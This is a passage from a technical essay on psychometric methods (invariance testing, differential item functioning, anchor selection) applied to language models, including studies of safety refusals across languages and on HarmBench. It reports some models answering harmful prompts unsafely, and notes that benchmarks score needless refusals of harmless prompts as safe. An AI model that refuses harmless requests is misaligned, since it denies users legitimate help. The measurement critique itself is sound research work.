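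Models' scores can also differ with the language of the questionnaire. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. Scores for purity, loyalty and authority were higher in Chinese, while scores for fairness and agreeableness were higher in English. They warn against assuming that the translations measure the same thing, but they did not test invariance, and nine models would be far too few to do so. Missing answers would be a problem even with more models. After up to five attempts per item, the models gave no usable answer to 17% of the English items and 9% of the Chinese ones, and these items were concentrated among those about feelings and social life.

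### Simulated respondents

Researchers can get hundreds of test-takers from one model by having it play different people. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* did this with GPT-4o mini in four studies of about 300 simulated Britons each. After comparing the simulated answers with real ones, the researchers tested invariance between simulated men and women. The CFI values were:

| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
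|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 | 0.554 |
| Confidence with digital technology | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.965 |

For the technology questionnaire, CFI fell by 0.021 at the scalar step, about twice the researchers' preset limit of 0.010. They describe the evidence for scalar invariance as limited, but they still count the hypothesis of invariance as supported, and in the abstract they report full invariance across gender without exception. Scalar invariance fails by their own rule, which requires both indices to stay within their limits. It would also fail under the looser limit of 0.02 that some researchers allow for loadings.

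RMSEA makes the misfit from equal intercepts look smaller because it spreads it over all the model's degrees of freedom. The study's $\chi^2$ values give an increase in RMSEA from 0.083 to 0.097, just within the 0.015 limit for the change. The model already had 539 degrees of freedom, and equal intercepts added only 19. Applying the same formula to the added constraints alone gives about 0.28, far above 0.08, a common ceiling for acceptable fit. This calculation is approximate because the study used a corrected $\chi^2$, but the correction is very unlikely to account for such a large value.

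So simulated men and women with the same confidence gave different average answers to at least some questions. The climate questionnaire failed much more clearly, and the fit of its configural model was already below the study's minimum of 0.900. Only the two questionnaires that the researchers had built from simulated answers passed at every level. The test was less demanding for these two, because the researchers had chosen their items for how well they worked in GPT-4o mini's answers.

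The comparisons with real people followed a similar pattern. The two older questionnaires failed scalar invariance. The two new ones passed or nearly passed it, with drops in CFI of 0.011 and 0.007, but failed at the strict level, where CFI fell to zero and 0.390. The simulated answers had a very different spread from the real ones, so individual scores are not comparable even when average trait levels are.

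It is also unclear what the covariances in such data describe. In the technology study, the prompts specified only age and gender, so two simulated 43-year-old women received the same instructions and differed only by chance. GPT-4o mini also answered all 25 questions in one reply, so each answer could depend on those before it. The simulated scores carried little specific information about the real people they stood for. Five of the six simulated subscales correlated more strongly with the real people's confidence in solving problems than with their scores on the same subscale. This would be expected if the simulation had captured little more than the effects of age and gender on general confidence. The researchers themselves raise the objection that treating repeated draws from one model as a population is a category error.

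Richer personas don't clearly solve this. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the job, sector, age and other details of 100 Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work as each employee. The best model scored 0.81 for resemblance to the human data, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to other employees (0.82). The employees' own answers scored 0.89. On a work engagement questionnaire, the factors for 10 of the 37 models matched the human ones no better than chance. The researchers also tried to test invariance but left the result out of their score because the factor models did not converge reliably.

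DIF in simulated answers can mislead in the same way. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, an April 2026 conference paper, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude answer a standard depression questionnaire as people of different backgrounds. Some items showed DIF between simulated men and women, but not in the same pattern as in human data. A developer who used these personas to screen a questionnaire could therefore remove sound items and keep biased ones. The researchers suggest that the DIF came more from sampling variation than from the wording of the items. If so, another batch of personas might show DIF on different items.

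### What a study of safety judgments would need

No published study has applied the full sequence, from configural to strict invariance, to a refusal, a harm label or a safety grade. The closest work uses item response models. Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts and tested individual items for differential item functioning (DIF). *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* used exploratory factor analysis to check whether one trait could account for refusals. This technique does not fix the factor pattern in advance or test whether loadings or intercepts are equal across languages.

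Both studies use models as test-takers, which limits what we can learn from the covariances about any one model. Suppose models that refuse questions about drugs also tend to refuse questions about weapons, because some developers are stricter than others about everything. A single factor would fit well, but this would not show that the two kinds of refusal change together within one model. Its developer might relax the rules on drugs and tighten those on weapons in the same update.

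The harm rubric avoids this by treating texts as the test-takers. The covariances then describe how one judge's scores vary across replies, and the sample can be large. If the judge scores each criterion separately, so that one score can't influence the next, a thousand replies in two versions take 8,000 calls for four criteria. Some of the covariance will reflect the replies themselves, since a reply with severe content may also be easy to act on. But both versions contain the same harmful content, so a difference in loadings or intercepts that exceeds chance must come from the apology.

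Many deployed filters return only one verdict per text, harmful or harmless, but factor analysis needs several scores per text because it models how scores covary. To test such a filter this way, researchers would have to combine its verdicts with those of other judges on the same texts, and the factor would then represent what the judges have in common.

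## Anchor items, and safety refusals in ten languages

DIF tests and multi-group factor analysis both compare groups at equal levels of a trait, so they need a scale on which a given level means the same thing in every group. Anchor items provide that scale only if they have no DIF, but an analyst can't test an item for DIF without such a scale. This problem was severe in a 2026 study of safety refusals in ten languages, and some of the study's results depend on how good its anchors were.

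### Why the choice of anchor matters

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, give a five-item example that also applies to refusals. Suppose five prompts all have a discrimination of 1. At the same level of caution, translation into Thai raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.6 for prompt 4 and 0.8 for prompt 5, and doesn't affect the other three. An analyst who doesn't know this picks prompt 5 as the anchor, and so assumes that its shift is zero.

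| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Change in average caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shifts | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0 |
| With prompt 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

Adding the change in caution to each prompt's shift gives the same log-odds in both rows. They therefore predict the same responses, and no amount of data can show which is right. With prompt 5 as the anchor, the models look more cautious in Thai than they are, and the three prompts that translation did not affect have the largest apparent DIF.

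Comparisons between prompts don't depend on the anchor. Prompt 5 shifted by 0.8 more than prompt 1 in both rows. Some methods test only such differences, but they can't identify which of the two prompts changed.

More anchors make the scale more precise but make it more likely that one of them has DIF. An analyst who uses every item as an anchor assumes that the shifts average to zero. Matching on the total score, as Mantel–Haenszel does, involves much the same assumption. According to *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, the total is a good matching criterion only if no item has DIF or the DIF cancels out between the groups.

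### Purification

Purification starts with a rough scale and tries to improve it. *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* describes a version in which every item begins as a possible anchor. The analyst tests all the items, removes the one with the strongest evidence of DIF, and repeats the process with the rest until none has significant DIF.

In the five-prompt example, a scale based on all five prompts puts zero at the average shift, 0.28. The unaffected prompts then seem to have shifted by −0.28, prompt 4 by +0.32 and prompt 5 by +0.52. With enough data, the analyst first removes prompt 5, which moves the zero to 0.15, and then removes prompt 4. The scale is now correct because it is based only on the three unaffected prompts.

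Now suppose translation raised three of the five prompts by 0.8 and left two alone. The average shift is 0.48, so relative to it the unaffected prompts appear to have shifted by −0.48 and the affected ones by only +0.32. Purification removes the two unaffected prompts and keeps the three affected ones as anchors. These three all shifted by the same amount, so nothing in the final analysis looks wrong. This is why Wallin and Huang warn that reaching a stable set of anchors does not show that the anchors are invariant.

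The method can go wrong well before the affected items are a majority. Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, notes that two-stage purification flags too many sound items when about a quarter or more of the items have DIF in the same direction. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, simulated a 40-item test in which 40% of the items favoured one group. One of the simpler methods they included tests each item against all the others and keeps the four with the least apparent DIF as anchors. It falsely flagged up to 25% of the sound items, when the intended rate was 5%. The rate rose with sample size because more data makes the errors from a biased scale statistically significant.

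*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies purification to language model benchmarks. It sorts items into cells by group and difficulty, then keeps the fixed fraction of each cell with the least DIF between model families. It always runs three rounds, whether or not the set of kept items has stopped changing. Keeping a fixed fraction guarantees that some anchors remain, but they may still have substantial DIF if most items do.

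### Assuming that most items did not change

Another approach is to assume that few items have DIF and to choose the scale that fits this assumption best. Without known anchors or some further assumption, DIF detection is "an ill-posed problem", according to *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023). Let $d_i$ be item $i$'s shift on any provisional scale. One criterion chooses the correction $c$ that makes the total amount of DIF as small as possible:

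$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c \sum_i |d_i - c|$$

When all items have the same discrimination, the median of the $d_i$ solves this. With true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is 0, which is correct. With shifts of 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the median is 0.8, and the analyst makes the same mistake as with purification.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) use this criterion in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* to derive confidence intervals and p-values for each item. Purification doesn't provide valid intervals or p-values, because it uses the same responses to choose the anchors and to test the other items, then treats the anchors as if they had been known in advance. Chen and colleagues' method still works only if a large enough proportion of items have no DIF.

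Halpin treats items with DIF as outliers. Each item gives its own estimate of the difference between the groups, and the method finds the value around which the estimates cluster, giving no weight to those far from it. The result stays within bounds as long as fewer than half of the items have DIF, and no method of this type can do better. Halpin acknowledges that this guarantee is weak, since a bounded estimate can still be quite inaccurate.

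Strobl and colleagues look for the scale on which DIF is most unequally distributed, using the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. When they simulated a test in which 60% of the items had shifted by the same amount, most methods treated the shifted majority as free of DIF and flagged the rest. They argue that it is equally valid to treat either group as the shifted one, because the responses show only that the items form two clusters. They recommend plotting the criterion for every possible scale so the analyst can see the alternative solution.

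Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks were steadiest across languages, so their anchors also depended on how the majority of questions behaved. Suppose that 60% of the questions became harder by the same amount in one language. Each of them could move past only the unaffected 40% in the difficulty ranking, while any of the 60% could move past an unaffected question. The affected questions would therefore tend to have the steadier ranks.

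### A model of refusals in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University, used MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 prompts in English and nine other languages. It tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek with various randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, which gave about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as safe.

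The model gives the probability that configuration $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$:

$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | Trait | The configuration's general tendency to respond safely |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | Language-specific deficit | How that tendency differs from English in language $L$ (negative means less safe) |
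| $\beta_i$ | Prompt hardness | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | Language difficulty | The change in hardness that all prompts share in language $L$ |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Prompt-by-language gap | The remaining change for this prompt in this language, which is its DIF |

The discrimination $\alpha_i$ has the same role as $a$ in the earlier formulas, and the deficit, language difficulty and gap are all zero in English. Because $\alpha_i$ multiplies all the other terms, gaps are not in logits. The median size of a gap was 0.46 and the mean discrimination was 2.72, so a typical gap changes the log-odds by about 1.25. If a configuration handles an average prompt safely 90% of the time in English, a gap of this size alone would reduce the rate to 72% in another language.

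The responses determine only the combined value of $\delta_{jL} - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL}$. The predictions stay the same if we raise a language's difficulty by 0.3 and lower all its gaps by 0.3, or if we add 0.3 to both the difficulty and every configuration's deficit. Dividing a language's total effect among the three terms therefore requires a constraint that doesn't come from the responses.

Zhang and colleagues did this partly with anchors. They excluded prompts that the configurations handled safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, then compared each remaining prompt between English and each other language using Lord's chi-square. The 40 prompts with the lowest average chi-square became the anchors. They then gave the anchors' gaps a narrow normal prior around zero, allowing only small gaps.

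The other 275 prompts received a horseshoe prior, which expresses the belief that most gaps are close to zero and a few are large. In its standard form,

$$\tau_{iL} \sim N(0,\, s^2\lambda_{iL}^2), \qquad \lambda_{iL} \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0, 1)$$

Here $s$ sets the general size of the gaps, and each gap has its own multiplier $\lambda$. The half-Cauchy distribution gives mostly moderate multipliers but occasionally very large ones. If $s = 1$ and a gap is measured with a standard error of 1, the prior removes a fraction $\kappa = 1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of the measured gap. Before any data come in, $\kappa$ has about a 20% chance of being below 0.1 and the same chance of being above 0.9, but only a 6% chance of being between 0.45 and 0.55. A plot of these probabilities is shaped like a horseshoe. The prior tends to erase small gaps and leave large ones almost intact, whereas a normal prior with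 a fixed spread would shrink both by the same proportion.

The horseshoe prior is another version of the assumption that most items did not change. If most prompts shift in the same direction in a language, the prior favours attributing that shift to the language and treating the exceptions as gaps.

### Models that were least safe in English

In this study, 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English, although earlier studies had found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. If each configuration's least safe language were random among the ten, it would be English for about six of them. The largest reversal of the earlier pattern was in xAI's Grok models, which responded unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok configurations without a reasoning step, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

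A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it didn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues used another model to check Grok's responses for this problem and found it in about 2% of the replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Excluding those replies changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 prompt–response pairs from the reversed configurations and confirmed that the English replies complied in detail while the others briefly refused.

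These comparisons use raw rates, so they don't depend on the anchors. But the 22 configurations, which include all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude, are not independent. Changing a model's randomness settings barely changed its trait estimate, so the whole study has about 16 distinct cases. With one configuration per model, the reversal appeared in 6 of 16 models.

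On a second benchmark, XSafety, the number of configurations showing the reversal was again 22, this time out of 53. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed it, and eight GPT configurations now did. The reversal therefore also occurs outside MultiJail, but which models show it depends on the prompts. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that it is a stable trait of certain model families.

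The estimated deficits were mostly negative for GPT and Claude and mostly positive for Grok and DeepSeek. The contrast between these families is sound, because adding the same amount to every deficit wouldn't change it, but the signs are less certain. The average deficit was −0.26, and adding 0.26 to every deficit and every language difficulty would bring that average to zero without changing the predictions.

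The estimated share of prompts that were harder in translation has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. These figures leave out the deficits, and would be higher if the average deficit counted as language difficulty.

### Translation, culture and the largest gaps

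To test whether bad translation could explain the gaps, Zhang and colleagues scored every translation with four automatic metrics, and native speakers rated all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Translations that scored better on the metrics had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10, or about 1% of the variance. The correlation with the human ratings was only −0.01.

A correlation this weak can still hide a few serious errors. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Those 40 had an average gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. Six of them had gaps among the 50 largest, when about two would be expected by chance. One Bengali translation changed illegal drugs to medicine, and a Chinese one changed drugging someone's drink to secretly drinking it. A model that answers the harmless version hasn't failed a safety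 test, so some of these gaps come from errors in the benchmark.

The researchers also asked the native speakers about 30 prompts that had large gaps despite perfect translations. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American agency or identity number. In five of the 12, they also thought the request sounded less threatening, less specific, or different in formality in their language. But the speakers did not assess well-translated prompts with small gaps. Those prompts might have mismatches just as often, because MultiJail was originally written in English and several of its prompts refer to American people or institutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore call culture a plausible contributor but not a confirmed cause.

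They also report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft and weapons offences. The result for theft depends heavily on one question about stealing a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Theft has 18 of the 100 largest gaps, with a mean of 4.02. Without that question's seven gaps and its smaller one in Chinese, the mean would be about 2.1, near the bottom of the categories. Because the question has a gap in so many languages, it may be unusual mainly in English, where it uses a slang term with a clear criminal meaning that could make it especially easy to refuse.

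The judge's errors could also look like gaps. Zhang and colleagues had Claude and Gemini regrade 9,450 responses. The three judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses to the 100 prompts with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% of the rest. Across all prompts, the link between disagreement and the size of the gap was weak. But if the judges all misread a language in the same way, they would agree and still create a gap.

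### One factor, and predictions for unseen data

The formula gives each configuration a single trait for all kinds of harm. To check this assumption, Zhang and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis. The first factor's eigenvalue, which reflects how much variance it explains, was 7.4 times the second's, above their threshold of 3. On XSafety the ratio was 3.3, so the case for one factor is much weaker there.

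They infer that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, but the data don't establish this. A strong general factor would also appear if some developers were stricter than others about every kind of harm.

"Caution" is also a better name than "safety" for the trait the study measured, because a model can raise its score by refusing reasonable requests. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, yet refusing these counted as a safe response.

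Next, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model could predict responses it had not seen. They held out every response from one model family, every response in one language, or a random 20%. They scored its predictions by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsafe one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

| Predictor | Family held out | Language held out | Random 20% held out |
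|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration's average rate | 0.500 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Rate for the same prompt and language | 0.863 | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| IRT model without the gaps | 0.807 | 0.875 | 0.887 |
| Full IRT model | 0.834 | 0.875 | 0.939 |

In the random test, including the gaps raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939, which is good evidence that the gaps are real. The full model also clearly outperformed the simple rates.

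A simple lookup scored higher than the IRT model on an unseen family, 0.863 against 0.834. It predicted that the new family would respond to each prompt in each language as the other families had. Zhang and colleagues explain that the IRT model had no data to place the new family on the trait scale, but the lookup had no data on that family either. The IRT model's assumptions, such as the shape of its curves and the shrinking of the gaps, probably discarded some information that the lookup kept.

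The IRT model did much better than the lookup on an unseen language, but the lookup was a weak baseline because it needs data from that language to do better than chance. Zhang and colleagues did not include a natural alternative, each prompt's average rate in the other nine languages, perhaps combined with the configuration's average. The gaps contributed nothing to this test, because the model can't estimate them for an unseen language.

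None of these results can show that the anchors are right. Moving part of an effect from the gaps to the language difficulty leaves every prediction the same, so a model with badly chosen anchors could predict just as well. The gaps were highly reliable, correlating at 0.90 between two halves of the data, but the same biased scale would produce similar errors in both halves.

### How well the anchors worked

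Zhang and colleagues first tried standard purification, which required each anchor to be invariant in all ten languages. This left no anchors, because every eligible prompt showed a gap in at least one language. When they also included prompts that were nearly always or nearly never handled safely, some anchors remained, but these covered too narrow a range of hardness to provide a useful scale. The estimates of language difficulty and of the gaps then correlated at 0.94 in absolute value, so the model could hardly separate them. A different set of anchors for each language might have worked better, since comparing Thai with English doesn't require a prompt to be invariant in Swahili.

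They then checked their 40 anchors with the two DIF tests that match on total scores. In logistic regression, the anchors had a median chi-square of 20, compared with 52 for the other eligible prompts. But the average anchor showed significant non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other prompts.

Mantel–Haenszel was much less useful. About 32% of its results, and 37% of those for the anchors, were undefined because too few test-takers fell into some score bands. Among the defined results, the anchors had a lower median chi-square than the other prompts but a larger median effect, 3.94 against 2.94 on the delta scale. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger effect to the method's instability and rely on logistic regression instead. That is reasonable with so many undefined results, but it means Mantel–Haenszel provides little support for the anchors.

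Even a clean result from these tests would be limited evidence. If most prompts had shifted in the same direction, the total score would have shifted too, and the affected prompts would look normal when compared at equal total scores. Logistic regression and Lord's chi-square could then both lead to the same wrong anchors.

The most informative check was a simulation in which Zhang and colleagues generated artificial responses, knowing which prompts had DIF, and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors had it. They ran three conditions 300 times each. In the balanced condition, half of the affected prompts became 0.46 harder and half became 0.46 easier. In the one-way condition, all of them became 0.46 harder. In the mixed condition, the changes in difficulty came from the real estimates, 59% of which were positive.

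| Prompts with DIF | Anchors with DIF if chosen at random | Balanced | Mixed | One-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The method chose almost entirely sound anchors when DIF was balanced. When DIF ran one way, it was only slightly better than random selection with 40% of the prompts shifted, and worse than random with 50% shifted. A tie between shifted and unshifted prompts would explain a result near the 50% expected from random selection, but not a worse one, so something else must also have pushed the selection towards the shifted prompts.

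The bottom row is probably the most relevant to the real data, because half of the estimated gaps were at least as large as 0.46. In the mixed condition, about 11 of the 40 anchors would then have DIF. This figure relies on the 59% split, which Zhang and colleagues estimated using the same anchors, so they acknowledge that the mixed condition checks consistency and does not provide independent validation. The simulation was also easier than the real problem in one respect, because it drew 61 unrelated test-takers instead of several configurations of each model.

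The horseshoe prior only modestly affected how well the model separated language difficulty from the average gap, reducing the absolute correlation between them from 0.19 to 0.08. With nine languages, a change this small could easily be due to chance, and two estimates can be uncorrelated even if both are biased.

Changing the reference language also changed which gaps looked largest. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model nine times, each time with a different language replacing English as the reference, and compared the lists of the 100 largest gaps. Two lists typically shared about 55 entries, far more than expected by chance, but a benchmark developer repairing the worst prompts would still get a substantially different list each time. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

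### Features that push most judgments the same way

Many features that matter for model judgments probably shift most items they affect in the same direction. For example, Liao and colleagues' judges became more lenient on most rules when they were given the full ruleset. Suppose a judge became more lenient by one logit on 40 of the 57 rules and did not change on the other 17. A researcher whose analysis assumes that few items changed would conclude that the exchanges had become less harmful by one logit and that the judge had become stricter on the 17 rules.

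The judge saw the same exchanges both times, so this description can't be true, even though it fits the verdicts perfectly. The analyst knows this from the experiment's design and can set the scale by holding the exchanges' harmfulness constant. The 40 rules then show their full shift and the 17 show none.

The same approach works when the test-takers are models. A model's weights are the same whether or not a prompt contains the feature, so researchers can define the model's caution by its responses to plain prompts and hold that value fixed. They can also include some prompts without the feature in both conditions. If they send each prompt in a separate conversation, the responses to these plain prompts can't depend on whether other prompts were changed. The plain prompts are therefore invariant by construction, which can't be guaranteed for items in a translated school test.

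With the trait fixed in this way, every effect of the feature appears as a change in the items, even an effect that is the same for all of them. For the language data, Zhang and colleagues could report the total change from English for each prompt and language, averaged over the configurations, as well as the gap. That total would not depend on the choice of anchors, but researchers would still need an assumption to divide it into a general effect and prompt-specific ones. Wallin and Huang advise reporting how much the conclusions change under other plausible assumptions, instead of choosing the version that fits best.

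This solution doesn't work when the groups contain different test-takers, such as models from two developers. The models may really differ in caution, so the analyst can't hold it constant, and the comparison still depends on finding prompts that work the same way for both.

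## Assumptions about the trait and the test-takers

Even with sound anchors, a DIF test can mislead if its score mixes several traits or if its test-takers are mostly versions of a few models. A large school test has thousands of unrelated pupils, whereas safety benchmarks usually have fewer than 200 models, many closely related. On some benchmarks, nearly all the models pass.

### Whether refusal is a trait

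Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Fitting an IRT model doesn't establish either condition. The software will estimate a trait from any table of responses, including one that mixes chess problems with requests for weapons advice. If newer language models did better on both, one number per model would predict the responses fairly well, even though nothing in the language models linked the two.

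Stewart and colleagues reply that refusal of harmful requests is a good candidate for a real attribute, because developers deliberately train models to refuse them. Human personality traits are weaker candidates. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personality Without Persons?* that psychologists developed and validated personality questionnaires for people. But we can know that training produces refusals without knowing how many dispositions it produces. A developer might teach a model one policy on weapons and an unrelated one on copyright.

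Benchmark scores can also be interpreted without assuming a trait. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) contrasts the causal view with representativism, which treats a benchmark as a sample of tasks and its score as a summary of performance on them. The paper suggests that most benchmark developers implicitly take this view, but objects that no set of items, however large, can be proved to represent everything of interest. A representativist can still run a DIF test and report that models with equal total scores differ on a certain prompt. But calling that prompt biased requires assuming a trait, because it means that something other than the trait influenced the response.

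### One trait or several on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues tested whether one trait could account for the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts. The prompts consist of 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer passage of context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The data came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford University. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B graded each reply on a five-point scale, and a reply passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

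The researchers hid a random 20% of the responses, fitted models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual response. The last column below converts each loss back to a typical probability, $e^{-\text{loss}}$. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% every time would give about 0.53 in that column.

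| Model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 0.63 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 0.72 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 0.72 |
| Two-parameter, any prompt can depend on any trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282–0.287 | 0.75 |
| Rasch, one trait per type of prompt | 3 | 0.263 | 0.77 |
| Two-parameter, one trait per type of prompt | 3 | 0.258 | 0.77 |
| Two-parameter, one trait per subject | 7 | 0.255 | 0.77 |

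The three-parameter model adds a floor to each prompt's curve, so that even a very incautious model has some chance of passing.

The first row makes the one-trait model look worse than it is. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the best two-parameter fit must match the training data at least as well as the best Rasch fit. The published fit statistics imply that it fit much worse, probably because the estimation method failed to find a good solution. A fairer comparison, which Stewart and colleagues also emphasise, is between the best one-trait model (0.322) and the three-trait model (0.258). Three traits predicted better in every split and from every random starting point, so the case against a single trait is still strong.

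Copyright accounts for much of the gap. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues explain that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that can't recite a song therefore passes the test even if it never refuses the request.

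With the copyright prompts removed, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome from about 0.75 to 0.76. One trait may therefore be enough for ranking models on these prompts. It may still be inadequate for a DIF test, which looks for small leftover differences on individual prompts, because a second trait would produce such differences.

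The researchers also found that several eigenvalues of the correlations between prompts were larger than those of random data. This is weaker evidence, because differences in difficulty and groups of related models can each produce additional large eigenvalues even when there is only one trait.

### Thirteen flags or one

Stewart and colleagues then looked for prompts on which OpenAI and Anthropic models differed at equal levels of refusal. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait and applied the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. They set two cutoffs using 5,000 simulated datasets without DIF. The ordinary cutoff gives each prompt a 5% chance of a false flag, and the strict one gives a 5% chance of any false flag in the whole set.

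| Models matched on | Prompts | Strict flags | Ordinary flags | Ordinary flags expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score for all prompts | 398 | 13 | 94 | 20 |
| Score for direct requests | 199 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| Score for contextual requests | 99 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Score for copyright requests | 100 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Matching within each type of prompt reduced the strict flags from 13 to 1. With logistic regression, they fell from 17 to 2. Matching within the seven subjects left two Mantel–Haenszel flags, both on cybercrime.

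The flags may have come from mixing traits. Suppose models A and B each pass 300 of the prompts. A passes 90 of the 100 copyright prompts and 210 of the other 298, while B passes 60 and 240. They count as equally strict on the single score, but A's pass rate is 30 percentage points higher than B's on copyright and 10 points lower on everything else. If one developer's models mostly resembled A and the other's mostly resembled B, many prompts would show DIF. The DIF would disappear if the models were matched on each type of prompt separately.

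But narrower matching can hide real differences between developers. If Anthropic's models refused every contextual request more often than their general caution would predict, a score based only on contextual requests would rise by the same amount, and a comparison at equal scores would show no difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't conclude that the developers treat the prompts alike.

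These explanations overlap, because under both, the two developers' models differ in how their strictness varies across types of request. That variation could reflect traits on which models in general differ, or something peculiar to these two companies. The three traits improved predictions across all 81 models, most of which came from other developers, so mixing traits probably explains much of the drop. A stronger test would estimate each model's strictness on contextual requests from a different benchmark, so that the prompts under test couldn't affect the matching.

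The ordinary flags fell only from 94 to 50, which is still two and a half times as many as expected by chance, so the drop was less complete than the strict flags' fall from 13 to 1 suggests. Some of the remaining 50 may reflect similarities among models from the same developer, which the simulations ignored. Some of the 13 strict flags may have come from bad matching, if the researchers took the single score from the poorly fitting two-parameter model. Because GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the 21 OpenAI models, a bias in its grading could also look like a difference between developers.

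The comparison between closed models and those with downloadable weights produced no strict flags, even though their average pass rates were 77.6% and 50.7%, respectively. That gap is consistent with impact, meaning a real difference in the trait.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 192 language models on eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They dropped prompts on which every language model got the same result, which left 5,067. They then fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, giving each language model one trait estimate per benchmark, and ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 language models with complete scores.

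One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%. CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The researchers preferred three factors but consider it firmly established only that there are at least two, because another common criterion indicated two and RMSEA was poor for every solution.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring replies |
|---|---|---|
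| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained similarity measure and a trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching strings of text |

The factors correspond exactly to the scoring methods, so they may partly reflect those methods. AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench all test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so if content alone determined the factors, we would expect all three to share one. String matching, for instance, might miss unusually phrased refusals, which would lower a model's scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Grading all the replies with the same judge would show how much of the factor structure remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries that they have not validated.

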